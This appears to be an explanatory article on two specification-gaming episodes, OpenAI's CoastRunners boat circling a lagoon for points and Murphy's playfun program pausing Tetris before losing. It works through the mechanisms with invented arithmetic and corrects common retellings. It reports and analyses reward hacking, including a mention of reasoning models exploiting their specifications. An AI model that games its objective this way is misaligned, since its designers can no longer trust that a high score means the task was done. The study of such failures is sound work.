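# The CoastRunners boat and the paused Tetris game: what the programs did and what retellings add

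## Two game-playing programs and what is said of them

The CoastRunners boat and the paused Tetris game are two episodes from the 2010s in which a program playing a video game did something its makers had not planned. In both cases, the people responsible published an account. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since retold the stories many times, often in a sentence or two, to illustrate how a program can do well by the measure its makers set and still fail at the task.

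Some retellings credit the programs with decisions or reasoning that the original accounts do not describe. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a racing boat outscores human players despite repeatedly catching fire. In one retelling, the boat chose to burn. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a program that paused Tetris just before it lost and left the game paused. In one retelling, the program reasoned that the only winning move is not to play. That line appears in the paper as Murphy's own joke about the result, echoing the film *WarGames*. The program's only output was a sequence of button presses.

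Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote up the boat story for OpenAI in December 2016. Researchers there had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for getting around it. The program ended up circling in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

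The Tetris story comes from a jokey but genuine April 2013 paper by the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII for SIGBOVIK, a satirical computer-science conference. The paper describes a program he had written to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. Murphy tried the program on several games. In Tetris, it stacked the falling pieces carelessly and did not complete any lines. It paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and never resumed.

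### Training and search

In AI research, an agent is a program that takes actions in an environment. For a game-playing agent, the environment is the game and the actions are button presses. Calling a program an agent doesn't imply that it has wishes or awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, uses a stricter definition of agency, which requires a system to steer consistently towards an outcome despite obstacles. We can say that a chess program meets even this definition without assuming that it wants to win.

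A reward is the number an agent is trained to increase, and it is often, but not always, the game's score. Game designers write scoring rules with human players in mind, whereas researchers can build a reward from anything they can measure, for example by giving +1 for a win at chess. For arcade-style games, the convention was to use the score, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues noted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI did the same with CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

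The researchers' actual goal may differ from both. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for success alone. Researchers therefore commonly reward the score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The only feedback they received was the score, which gave no indication that anyone objected to this.

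The boat's agent was trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent receives information about the state of the game and takes an action, the game advances, and the training procedure records any reward that follows. Over many rounds, the procedure adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Reward is totaled over time as r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step, though many methods give somewhat less weight to later rewards. An action that earns nothing immediately can therefore still become more frequent if points tend to follow it.

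Adding up rewards in this way can favour behaviour the designer did not intend. Suppose one route through a game brings 100 points and ends the run, while another brings only 6 points but can be repeated 20 times in the same period, for a total of 120. If the agent finds the second route often enough during training, the procedure will reinforce it. The designer's preference for the first route has no effect because it is not part of the sum.

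Training of this kind produces a policy, a rule that takes in the agent's current situation and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action. A programmer can write a policy by hand ("if there is a wall ahead, turn left"), but in reinforcement learning it typically starts out close to random and training shapes it. A finished policy can steer a boat in circles without containing any statement of what the circles are for.

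Many learned policies are neural networks, which consist of simple numerical units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units. Machine learning that uses networks with many layers is called deep learning, and its combination with trial-and-error training is called deep reinforcement learning. In a typical game-playing system of this type, the network receives the screen image and outputs the next button press. Reinforcement learning can also work without a deep network, and most uses of deep learning, such as recognising objects in photographs, involve no game and no reward.

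An agent can also find its moves by search. It tries possible actions in a simulation of the game, sees where each one leads, and then plays the one with the best prospects. Chess programs have long worked this way, because the value of a move depends on the positions that can follow it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go that explores branching lines of possible moves from the current position. AlphaZero also learned by training, so one system can combine training and search.

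Murphy's program relied mostly on search. It ran each game in an emulator, software that imitates the console, so it could save the exact state of play, try some button presses, inspect the console's memory and go back. It first learned from a recording of Murphy's own play, and it kept making small adjustments to its stock of button presses during the game. But it chose each move by comparing simulated continuations, and it had no neural network.

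The two programs' actions call for different kinds of explanation. When the boat turned left, it did so because turning left in similar situations during training had tended to come before points. Murphy's program chose a button press mainly because of the continuations it had just simulated and how it ranked them.

### Specification gaming

Both stories usually appear as examples of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The boat is one of their examples. In another, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and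 colleagues blame the specification, because a learning algorithm that finds such a solution is doing what it was designed to do.

Reward hacking is another name for the same thing. Dharna and colleagues divide the cases into two overlapping groups. In some, the reward is flawed, and the agent collects it in ways the scoring rules allow. In others, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. They place the boat in the first group but add that the course layout also mattered, since the agent would probably not have learned to circle without a lagoon or with the targets placed differently.

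The paused Tetris game is a less clear case of specification gaming. Nobody wrote a reward for the program, which derived its measure of progress from the recording of Murphy's play. *The AI Risk Spectrum* still lists it as specification gaming, and the broad definition allows this, since a measure inferred from an example is a specification of sorts. The games site Kotaku quoted Victoria Krakovna, who keeps a well-known list of examples, as calling the category somewhat vague but meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By that test, the careless stacking in Tetris looks like ordinary bad play. But Murphy suspected that it too came from the measure, because each placed piece earns a few points and so probably registers as progress.

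A writer who calls the boat a case of specification gaming makes no claim about what the program knew or wanted, although "gaming" and "hacking" both suggest a cheat who knows the rules and bends them. The definition depends only on how an outcome compares with the specification and with what the designer intended.

The term also covers much newer systems. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models trained to work through a problem before answering. Every model exploited its specifications at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings. These models often write out intermediate steps, where a reader can look for an argument. The boat agent and Murphy's program left no such text, so a retelling that quotes their thoughts must have made them up.

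### Errors in retelling

The primary report of an episode is the account published by the people who built or ran the program. This is OpenAI's post for the boat and Murphy's paper for Tetris. Any later account is a retelling, even if the same people wrote it, because their memory or emphasis may have changed.

Added intent is a purpose, wish, choice or piece of reasoning that a retelling attributes to the program without support from the primary report. An invented example is "The boat decided that the points were worth a few fires." OpenAI reported that the boat caught fire and that it scored highly. The invented sentence adds that the boat weighed the fires against the points. A reader who believes it will suppose that the agent had some measure of how bad fire is and chose to disregard it.

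Purposeful language in a retelling may have support in the primary reports, which also contain such language. OpenAI wrote of the agent's "strategy" and said that it timed its movement to hit the targets as they reappeared. A reteller who writes that the boat timed its turns to meet the targets has therefore added nothing. Whether such wording suits a trained policy is a separate question, and it applies equally to the original reports and the retellings.

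Misattribution is crediting an episode to the wrong person, organisation, method or game. An example is "DeepMind's neural network paused Tetris just before losing." The sentence describes the event correctly and adds no motive, but the program was Murphy's and contained no neural network. The mistake about the method matters because someone who believes that a neural network learned to pause will look for an explanation in a training process that never took place. Specialists also make such mistakes. Dharna and colleagues, who set out to verify the anecdotes they collected, call CoastRunners an Atari game, but the image description in OpenAI's post refers to a web game.

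Conflation is merging details of two different programs or episodes into one story, as in "OpenAI's agent circled for points and paused the race whenever it was about to lose." The circling comes from CoastRunners and the pausing from Tetris. Merging them makes two unrelated systems, built more than three years apart, look like one versatile cheat. Conflation can be harder to spot than a wrong name, since a quick search will turn up support for each half of the sentence. It also combines easily with other errors. For example, adding "because it hated losing" to the same sentence would also attribute an intent to the program.

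A reader can check one of these stories in a fixed order. The first step is to find the primary report, because a retelling that cites another retelling may only repeat its mistakes. The second is to establish whether the program learned its behaviour through training, searched for it during play or did some of each, and what number or ordering it was built to increase. The reader then compares the retelling with the report clause by clause, marks anything the retelling has added, and checks that the maker, date, method and game are right. Words of intent, such as "chose", "wanted" and "reasoned", come last, because the reader has to know what the program computed before judging whether anything in that computation fits the word.

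## What OpenAI reported about the boat, and why fire did not stop it

### The post, claim by claim

Clark and Amodei wrote that most people who play CoastRunners take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Points come instead from hitting targets, but these lie along the route, so in ordinary play people who race well also tend to score well.

OpenAI relied on that link when it put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark, a set of racing games for comparing reinforcement learning systems. The placement of the targets broke the link, because the three in the lagoon kept reappearing and the boat could keep earning points by circling there. If each target had given points only once, the boat would have had to move on to earn more.

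The post compares scores in two ways, and retellings usually repeat only one, that the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players. Clark and Amodei also made a stronger claim, that circling scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. They did not say how they established this, how many people played, or what those players were trying to do. If the players were trying to finish the race, as Clark and Amodei thought most people would, the 20 percent figure compares people doing one task with a program doing another. It is good evidence that circling in the lagoon earned many points, but weak evidence that the agent handled a boat better than a person, since a person who set out to collect points might have circled too.

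OpenAI reported that the boat outscored a normal finish "despite repeatedly catching on fire, crashing into other boats, and going the wrong way". The word "despite" suggests that a reader would expect a boat that keeps catching fire to score low, but it leaves open whether the fires lowered the score. A runner can win despite a heavy cold that slowed her down, but she can also win despite being the outsider, which has no effect on her speed.

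The rest of the sentence supports this weaker reading. "Despite" also applies to going the wrong way, and a boat turning in a circle has to point the wrong way for part of every turn. Under the scoring that Clark and Amodei described, going the wrong way does not in itself lose points. "Despite" does fit badly with the idea that the fires earned the points, which would more naturally have been worded as "by catching fire" or "because it caught fire".

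The post leaves out much of what would explain the fires. Clark and Amodei did not name the learning algorithm, describe a network, or report how many points a target was worth or how long a run lasted. They also did not give the training time or the number of training runs, so a reader can't tell whether every agent they trained ended up in the lagoon or only this one. They said only that the boat kept catching fire, and did not explain what set it alight, whether the flames slowed it, or whether the game took points away. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists OpenAI's post as its only report and adds no technical detail.

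### What the Universe software adds

Clark and Amodei presented the boat as an example from their experiments with Universe, software that OpenAI had released 16 days earlier. According to the release announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a program playing a game through the software receives the pixels on the screen and sends back key presses and mouse movements, as a person at a computer would, with no access to the game's code. The games run in real time, and the developers warned in the documentation for OpenAI's *Universe* that an agent cannot take "thinking breaks", because the game carries on whether or not the agent acts.

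According to the announcement, OpenAI built a neural network to read scores off the screen in Flash games, and sent them to the agent as rewards over a separate channel. Software could read Atari scores directly from memory, but Flash games, which ran in a web browser, stored their scores in too many different ways for that. The first release included 1,000 Flash games, of which 100 had reward functions.

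OpenAI's announcement mentioned training agents on several racing Flash games but did not name CoastRunners, so it is an inference, though probably a correct one, that the boat's reward was read from the screen in this way. If it was, the fire could have affected the agent's training in only two ways. The flames were presumably visible, so they would have been among the pixels the agent received. The fire would also have made the score rise more slowly if the game deducted points for it, or if it slowed the boat so that the boat reached fewer targets. The agent could have learned to respond to flames, but only if doing so tended to bring more points.

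The post does not include code for the boat's agent. The nearest thing is OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), which the company released for others to build on. It uses A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which several copies of an agent play at the same time and pool what they learn. Its network has four layers that process the image and a memory component that carries information from one frame to the next. When it plays a Flash game, it acts five times a second and receives a greyscale image shrunk to 200 by 128 pixels, so a fire would appear to an agent like this as a patch of changed brightness.

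OpenAI also gave training times for the starter agent on Neon Race, another racing game. With 16 copies running, the agent reached 80 percent of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about 12. These figures roughly show the scale of such experiments at the time, but they do not describe the boat. OpenAI had tuned the starter agent for the table-tennis game Pong, made no promises about other games, and did not say that the agent had ever played CoastRunners.

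It is also unclear whether the boat's agent began training from scratch. A post on the developers' blog of Kongregate, a games site that was a partner in Universe, describes a common way to give agents a head start, in which they first learn to imitate recordings of human players and then go on to reinforcement learning. The boat's agent may not have had this head start. In their post, Clark and Amodei proposed learning from demonstrations as a way to avoid the circling, because most humans would try to complete the course. That proposal would be odd if the agent had already copied human races, though later training on the score could have overwritten what it had copied.

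When OpenAI announced a successor to Universe in *Retro Contest*, it wrote that it had not been able to get good results from Universe, partly because detecting the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. The exact figure of 20 percent may therefore be inaccurate, but there is little reason to doubt the circling. If the software read the score correctly, one would expect the boat to keep returning to three targets worth points.

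The game's rules would settle more than the software can. The portal page JoriGames' *Coast Runners* gives the aim as reaching the finish line first, which agrees with Clark and Amodei about the goal most players see. The genre doesn't show how the game treated damage. According to the database entry LaunchBox's *Coaster Racer*, players of that 2010 Flash game about cars on roller-coaster tracks earned cash based on their finishing position and how much damage their car had taken. Its rules are not those of Coast Runners, but they show that a racing game could penalize damage, so a reteller who writes that the boat faced no penalty for catching fire is guessing.

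### When training would leave the fire in place

Some arithmetic shows how much fire would have to cost before training removed it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the boat takes 10 seconds to circle the lagoon and hits three targets worth 10 points each, which makes 30 points a loop. Suppose also that the training method discounts later points, so that a point 10 seconds away counts for 0.9 of a point now. For simplicity, let each loop's points arrive as the loop begins. A boat that circles forever then has a discounted total of

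30 + 30 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.9² + … = 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300.

A boat that races instead takes 60 seconds to finish. Let it collect 20 points at the start of every 10-second stretch, plus a bonus of 100 points with the last of them, after which the run ends. Clark and Amodei mentioned no finishing bonus, so this one tilts the example towards the race. Its total is

20 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵) + 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 94 + 59 = 153.

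The loop is worth nearly twice as much as the race because it keeps yielding points after the race is over. In the first minute, the race yields more, 220 points against 180 before discounting.

With fire added, the boat can either follow a fast line round the lagoon and burn, or a careful line that takes 12 seconds and avoids the fire. For a loop of *t* seconds, the total is the points per loop divided by 1 − 0.9^(*t*/10). The table gives the totals under different rules for fire, with the race for comparison.

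| What the boat does | Seconds per loop | Points per loop | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the race | – | – | 153 |
| Circles carefully without fire | 12 | 30 | 253 |
| Circles and burns, at no cost | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Circles and burns, and fire slows it | 15 | 30 | 205 |
| Circles and burns, losing 10 points a loop | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Circles and burns, and the run ends after three loops | 10 | 30 | 81 |

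If catching fire carries no penalty, the route on which the boat burns scores 300 and the careful route scores 253, because avoiding fire takes time. Training would therefore favour the route with fires. If the careful route were just as fast, the two would score the same and training would favour neither. How often the boat caught fire would then depend on what the agent happened to learn first.

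When fire slows each loop to 15 seconds, the burning line's score falls to 205, below that of the careful line. An agent that tried the careful line often enough would collect more reward from it, so training would tend to remove the burning. Deducting 10 points a loop has much the same effect. In both cases the boat would keep circling, because even the burning loop scores more than finishing the race. Fire would have to slow the loop to about 21 seconds before finishing scored more than burning, and the careful loop would still score more than either.

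Occasional fires are harder to train away. Suppose the fast line leads to a fire in only one loop out of ten, at random, and each fire adds 5 seconds to that loop. The fast line is then worth about 287, compared with 253 for the careful line, because driving carefully adds 2 seconds to every loop while the fires add an average of only half a second. Training would leave these fires in place even though each one delays the next points.

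Real training adjusts the policy according to what the agent happened to try, rather than comparing finished totals like this. The agent can therefore also keep catching fire when this lowers its score, because it rarely tried anything better or because training stopped early. Discounting may also be much steeper. The starter agent's code multiplies future reward by 0.99 at each action. At five actions a second, a point 10 seconds away counts for about 0.6 and a point a minute away for about 0.05. With that discount, even a large bonus at the end of a one-minute race would count for very little at the start.

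According to the 2016 post, the burning boat outscored any normal finish, so the fires must have reduced its score by less than the lagoon's advantage over finishing normally. The fires also can't have ended the run at once if "repeatedly" means several times in one run, which is the natural reading. Fire may not have reduced the score at all, or it may have reduced it less than avoiding fire would have. It is also possible that a boat without fires would have scored even more, and that training never got that far. None of these explanations requires the agent to have had any measure of how bad fire is.

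Penalizing fire would probably not have sent the boat to the finish line. In the example, a penalty only moves the boat from the burning loop to the careful one. Clark and Amodei proposed remedies for the circling instead. They suggested having the agent imitate human players, or having people rate its runs, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. They also suggested training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward, which might give priority to finishing because racing games usually do. But they warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as a small matter where the stakes were higher. They did not report testing any of these remedies on CoastRunners.

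### A boat race on a grid

A year later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a much simpler problem on the same idea. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test environments in which an agent moves one cell at a time across a board. One of them is a boat race, for which the paper cites Clark and Amodei's post. DeepMind trained its own agents for this race, separate from the one that steered the boat in the lagoon.

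The track is a ring, and some of its cells carry arrows pointing clockwise. The agent receives 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point at every step, the default penalty across the set of environments. A run lasts 100 steps. The designers wanted the agent to complete laps as fast as possible. They measured this with the winding number, the total clockwise movement minus the total anticlockwise movement, and hid that measure from the agent.

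The loophole is to step onto an arrow, step back off and repeat. Each pair of steps earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, or about 50 points over a run. According to Leike and colleagues, driving round the track earns the same score. But the loophole keeps the winding number close to zero, since every step forward is followed by a step back.

The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for 1 million steps each with 20 random seeds. They discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C was often unstable. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward but did poorly on the hidden performance measure. The agents moved back and forth on the track instead of completing the race.

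In CoastRunners, circling scored more than finishing, which is enough to explain why the boat circled. On the grid used by Leike and colleagues, moving back and forth earns the same reward as completing laps, so something besides the reward must explain why the agents dithered. Random moves are probably more likely to produce the two-step pattern than a full lap, but they did not test this.

They did identify the problem, which is that the reward is not "potential shaped". In potential shaping, the designer assigns a number to every position and rewards the agent for the change in that number from one step to the next. Leaving discounting aside, moving forward and then back earns nothing overall. A complete lap also earns nothing, because it ends where it began, so the designer would still need a separate reward for finishing one.

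The grid has no fire, damage or other boats, so it can't help explain the burning. It is also dated, with tiny networks and algorithms that were recent in 2017. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but found mixed evidence on whether they do so more often.

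## How Tom Murphy's program played Tetris and why it stayed paused

CoastRunners came with a score, and OpenAI trained its agent to raise it. Murphy wanted to automate Nintendo games without telling the software anything about them, so it first needed some measure of progress. He divided the work between two programs. According to *Learnfun and Playfun*, Murphy's abstract for a conference talk, learnfun deduces from a person's play what "winning" is, and playfun searches for the button presses that "win" the most (quotation marks in the original).

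### Learnfun: a measure of progress from a recording

The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. With so little room, game programmers usually kept each important fact at a fixed location. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and another the current level. An emulator given the same button presses always behaves the same way, so Murphy needed to record only his presses. Learnfun could replay them and read the whole memory at every frame, 60 times for each second of play.

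Learnfun looks for bytes that went up as Murphy played, and ignores the picture and the sound. It is based on the assumption that doing well always makes some number rise. That assumption fails in a game like The Karate Kid, where the player has to bring the opponent's health down, and playfun fought badly there.

Even when progress does mean a rising number, one byte is often not enough. After World 1-4 in Super Mario Bros. comes World 2-1, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 just as the player moves ahead. Learnfun gets round this by comparing bytes in order of importance, much as a dictionary compares letters. For a world *w* and a level *ℓ*,

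⟨w₁, ℓ₁⟩ < ⟨w₂, ℓ₂⟩ if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and ℓ₁ < ℓ₂.

World 2-1 ranks above World 1-4 under this rule, because the level matters only when the worlds are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering. It can use any number of bytes, and the bytes need not be related. For example, it could compare the world first, then lives, then part of the score.

Learnfun builds an ordering one byte at a time, starting from an empty list that ranks all moments as equal. At each stage it takes the pairs of neighbouring frames that are still tied and picks, at random, a byte that doesn't fall across any of those pairs and rises across at least one. Suppose a recording passes through 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 and 2-1, where the first number is the world and the second is the level. The level byte can't come first, because it falls from 4 to 1 at the end. The world byte can come first because it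 never falls, and the level byte can follow because it falls only when the world byte rises. Learnfun stops when no remaining byte qualifies.

An ordering made this way may be useless, because the random choice might land on the high byte of the score, which goes up perhaps once in the whole recording. Even a good byte can briefly break the rule, as when Mario steps back to get around an obstacle. Learnfun therefore makes many orderings, some from the full recording, some from each tenth of it, and some from memories sampled at wider intervals. It weights each ordering by how far it climbed between the start and end of the recording. An ordering that rose from near its lowest value to near its highest gets a weight close to 1, and one that finished lower than it began gets 0.

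This weighted collection is the objective function. Murphy avoided looking up what the chosen bytes meant so that he would not be tempted to tailor the method to one game.

Learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into motifs of ten frames, a sixth of a second each, and counts how often each motif occurs. The controller has eight buttons, which gives 256 combinations in every frame, most of them pointless. Murphy had first tried testing all 256 at each frame and choosing the best, but Mario at most twitched in place, because a single frame's press rarely affects progress by the next frame. Motifs limit the search to things a person actually did, such as holding the right button to run. They also include whatever else the person pressed, such as Start, which gets through the menus but pauses a game once it is under way.

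### Playfun: forty futures at a time

Playfun uses the orderings and motifs to play the game. It contains no neural network. It keeps 40 futures, each a list of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. It first fills them with randomly drawn motifs, mostly favouring those that were common in the recording.

To choose a move, playfun cuts the first ten frames off every future and uses these openings as its candidates. If some are duplicates, it adds random motifs to bring the number back to 40. For each candidate, it loads a save state of the current moment, plays the candidate, and from there plays out each of the 40 shortened futures. After each future, it compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. That makes 1,600 simulated endings for every sixth of a second of play. Murphy needed about an hour on a high-end desktop computer to produce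 1,000 frames, or about 16 seconds of the game.

A candidate's score adds up the gains in those futures where the orderings went up. Futures that turn out badly add nothing, so the score can't fall below zero. Murphy called this method optimistic. The rationale is that playfun controls what comes next, so one excellent continuation can be worth more than several mediocre ones. The excellent one also stays in the pool, so playfun doesn't have to find it again.

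Playfun plays the highest-scoring candidate as the next ten frames of the game. It then scores the futures, this time counting losses as well as gains across all the candidates. It discards the five worst futures, replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and adds random motifs to any that have become too short. Then it repeats the process. It also adjusts the weights of the motifs as it plays, and occasionally revisits a stretch of recent play to test whether a changed version would have produced a better result.

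Neither program has a rule against losing. Murphy introduced the futures partly to keep Mario alive, but playfun can detect a death only through its effect on memory. In Super Mario Bros., the memory hardly changes until the game puts Mario back at a checkpoint, so a future has to be long enough to reach that moment. Playfun also does little to avoid a death that sets it back only slightly. In World 1-3, Mario jumped straight into the first pit. Murphy believed this was because dying there sent Mario back only one screen, the objective function did not include lives, and the other futures were probably making no progress. In Pac-Man, playfun ran into the ghosts once the last dots were too far away for any future to reach.

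Murphy tuned the programs on Super Mario Bros. and then ran them on the other games with the same settings. Each result came from the first run on a short recording of his own play, and he reported every game he tried. He therefore did not adjust the programs for Tetris or select the pause as the oddest of many attempts. But the pause comes from a single run, so the paper doesn't show how often playfun would end a game of Tetris this way.

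### The Tetris run

Playfun did badly at Tetris from the first screen. The game opens with menus for the mode and the music, and playfun kept entering a menu and going back to the title, so it took several seconds to start. Murphy judged its placement of the falling pieces "worse than random". As the screen filled, a little of its play looked like Tetris, but it completed no lines before the pause.

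The game's rules only partly support Murphy's suspicion that points for placing pieces encouraged the careless stacking. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a guide to how the game works, a piece that completes no line earns a small bonus only if the player holds Down until it locks into place. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, which works through the game's machine code, describes the same rule.

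Other numbers in the game's memory go up whether or not the player holds Down. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, which lists what the game stores at each memory location, includes a count of the pieces since the console was switched on and a separate count for each of the seven shapes. When Murphy charted the learned orderings, some of them rose at what he took to be the moments when pieces landed. He inferred that these orderings included the score, but they may have included the piece counts instead. In either case, an ordering would rise sooner if a piece landed sooner.

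The memory map lists a byte for each cell of the board but none for the height of the stack or the gaps in it, so no single number measures how neatly the pieces are packed. The count of completed lines rises with good play, but futures assembled from random motifs would seldom complete a line, so the count probably gave the search little guidance.

Playfun also couldn't look far enough ahead to discover what a bad stack leads to. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* records that a piece drops one row every 48 frames at the game's slowest speed. At that rate, a piece would take over 900 frames to reach the floor of an empty board, longer than Playfun's longest future of 13 seconds. Murphy did not report the speed of his run, and holding Down makes a piece fall much faster, but 13 seconds is still a small part of a game. Playfun's futures would have reached the end of the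 game only when the stack was already high, which is probably why its play improved a little near the top.

Murphy called the pause the only clever thing in the run, then joked, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play." The joke refers to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military supercomputer almost starts a nuclear war. To stop it, the characters make it play tic-tac-toe against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. The computer then runs through its scenarios for nuclear war, finds that none has a winner, and tells its creator that the only winning move is not to play.

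Murphy did not name the film, so a reader who doesn't recognise the line could take it for a finding. Playfun did not reach a conclusion like the film computer's, since it compared outcomes no more than about 13 seconds away. It also did not stop playing. Until the run ended, it kept simulating futures and committing to button presses ten frames at a time, while the game stayed paused.

### The pause that ended in Bubble Bobble

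The same program, Playfun, also paused Bubble Bobble, but it later resumed play. In that game, the player controls Bub, a dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Playfun wasted Bub's early lives, perhaps because dying was a quick way to reach the corner where he reappears. On the last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. It later reached the fifth level, although Murphy's own recording had stopped at the start of the fourth.

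Pausing can help playfun because its futures keep changing while the game stands still. At every step it uses up ten frames from the front of each future and adds new random presses to those that run short. The monsters stay where they were, so after enough steps, presses that would have been too early or too late while they were moving may fit the frozen position. Resuming the game then scores better than staying paused. Murphy described this as burning through the futures until a good one came along. Those 17 seconds of waiting took his computer about an hour to compute.

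### What could have produced the Tetris pause

Murphy did not fully explain the Tetris result. His comments on the two games suggest a three-part explanation: the end of the game looks bad in the simulated futures, a paused game still looks like slight progress, and the search can press Start. The evidence is stronger for some of these parts than for others.

Murphy linked the pause to the approaching end of the game, writing in the caption to a picture of the final stack that "Death is imminent, so playfun pauses the game". He did not say which bytes make a finished game look worse than one still in progress. The score, the line count and the counts of each shape are likely candidates, if a simulated future continues past the end into a new game that resets them to zero. If those numbers did not reset, playfun's measure would not penalize losing, and the pause would need another explanation.

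Murphy used rising counters to explain pausing only in Bubble Bobble. He wrote that paused states "probably look like modest progress" because some bytes continue to advance, such as the one that marks the current position in the music. He had met a similar effect while developing playfun. In some runs, the motif for pressing no buttons took over every future because waiting lets the console's internal counters climb, and he had to limit how much weight a motif could gain. For Tetris, he noted that some of the learned orderings appeared to contain frame counters, which rose smoothly through the whole recording. He did not say whether they also rise while Tetris is paused.

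Players have since shown that a paused game of Tetris is not completely frozen. They did this in tool-assisted runs, where they work out the button presses frame by frame in an emulator. In a maximum-score run on TASVideos, two players waited in the pause so that the game would deal them the pieces they wanted. *Submission #7265* (trapmix21, 2021) is a short run made only to demonstrate the trick. It works because the random number that determines the pieces keeps changing during the pause. But the number jumps up and down, so it is a poor candidate for an ordering.

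A frame counter would be a better candidate for a value that kept rising during the pause. Data Crystal lists a two-byte timer for Tetris and calls its first byte a frame counter, but doesn't specify what it does during a pause. The action game Super C has two frame counters, one that continues during a pause and one that stops, according to Data Crystal's *Super C (NES)/RAM map*, so that game doesn't show which happens in Tetris. A counter may plausibly have kept rising in Murphy's paused game, but his paper doesn't confirm it.

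The evidence is best for the role of the Start button. Murphy said it was among the motifs for both Tetris and Bubble Bobble because he had pressed it to get through the menus while recording. Playfun went back and forth between the Tetris menus, which shows how readily its search used the button. Murphy was dissatisfied with this but did not want to just ban Start. Because playfun seemed to use it as a way of waiting in Bubble Bobble, he suggested giving the program an option to skip a turn instead.

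Murphy, using his nickname Tom 7 (2013), returned to the problem that August in *Learnfun & Playfun*, the instructions for his code. He told users they could edit their recordings to leave just one frame of Start at the beginning, and let them decide whether this was cheating. With such a recording, playfun would have had little chance to pause Tetris. Start could still have appeared when playfun altered a future, because one of the alterations swaps Start with Select. Murphy acknowledged that pausing sometimes improves play by letting the program wait when all its futures are bad, but he warned that a program that pauses a lot "probably has no idea what it's doing".

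### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the three parts can combine. Suppose the memory consists of three bytes: the score, the number of pieces so far, and a clock that keeps running during a pause. Suppose also that learnfun has produced two orderings, ⟨score, clock⟩ with a weight of 2 and ⟨pieces⟩ with a weight of 1. An ordering adds its weight to a future's total if the bytes rank higher under that ordering at the end of the future than at the start, and adds nothing otherwise.

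Say the score is 12, the piece count is 30 and the clock reads 100. A future can end in one of three ways:

- A piece lands and play continues. The score is now 14, the count 31 and the clock 150. Both orderings have risen, so the future earns 3.
- The game is paused. The score is still 12 and the count still 30, but the clock reads 150. The scores tie, so the clock decides and ⟨score, clock⟩ rises. The future earns 2.
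- The game ends and a new one begins. The score and the count are 0 and the clock reads 150. Both orderings have fallen, so the future earns 0. The clock makes no difference here, because the score comes before it in the ordering and has already dropped.

The two candidate moves are dropping the piece and pressing Start. This example uses four futures instead of 40 to keep the sums short. Three contain no press of Start, and the fourth begins with one. The table shows each candidate's score when the stack is low, when one more landing will end the game, and after playfun has paused at that point.

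| Position | Candidate | Three futures without Start | One future with Start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stack | Drop the piece | 3 + 3 + 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Low stack | Press Start | 2 + 2 + 2 | 3 | 9 |
| One landing from the end | Drop the piece | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One landing from the end | Press Start | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Already paused | Drop the piece (no effect) | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0 | 6 |
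| Already paused | Press Start (resumes play) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the stack is low, dropping the piece scores 12 and pressing Start scores 9. A landing raises both orderings and a pause raises only one, so playfun keeps stacking. When one more landing will end the game, dropping the piece scores 0 in every future. Pressing Start scores 2 in each of the three futures that leave the game paused, and 0 in the fourth, where playfun presses Start again, resumes play and loses.

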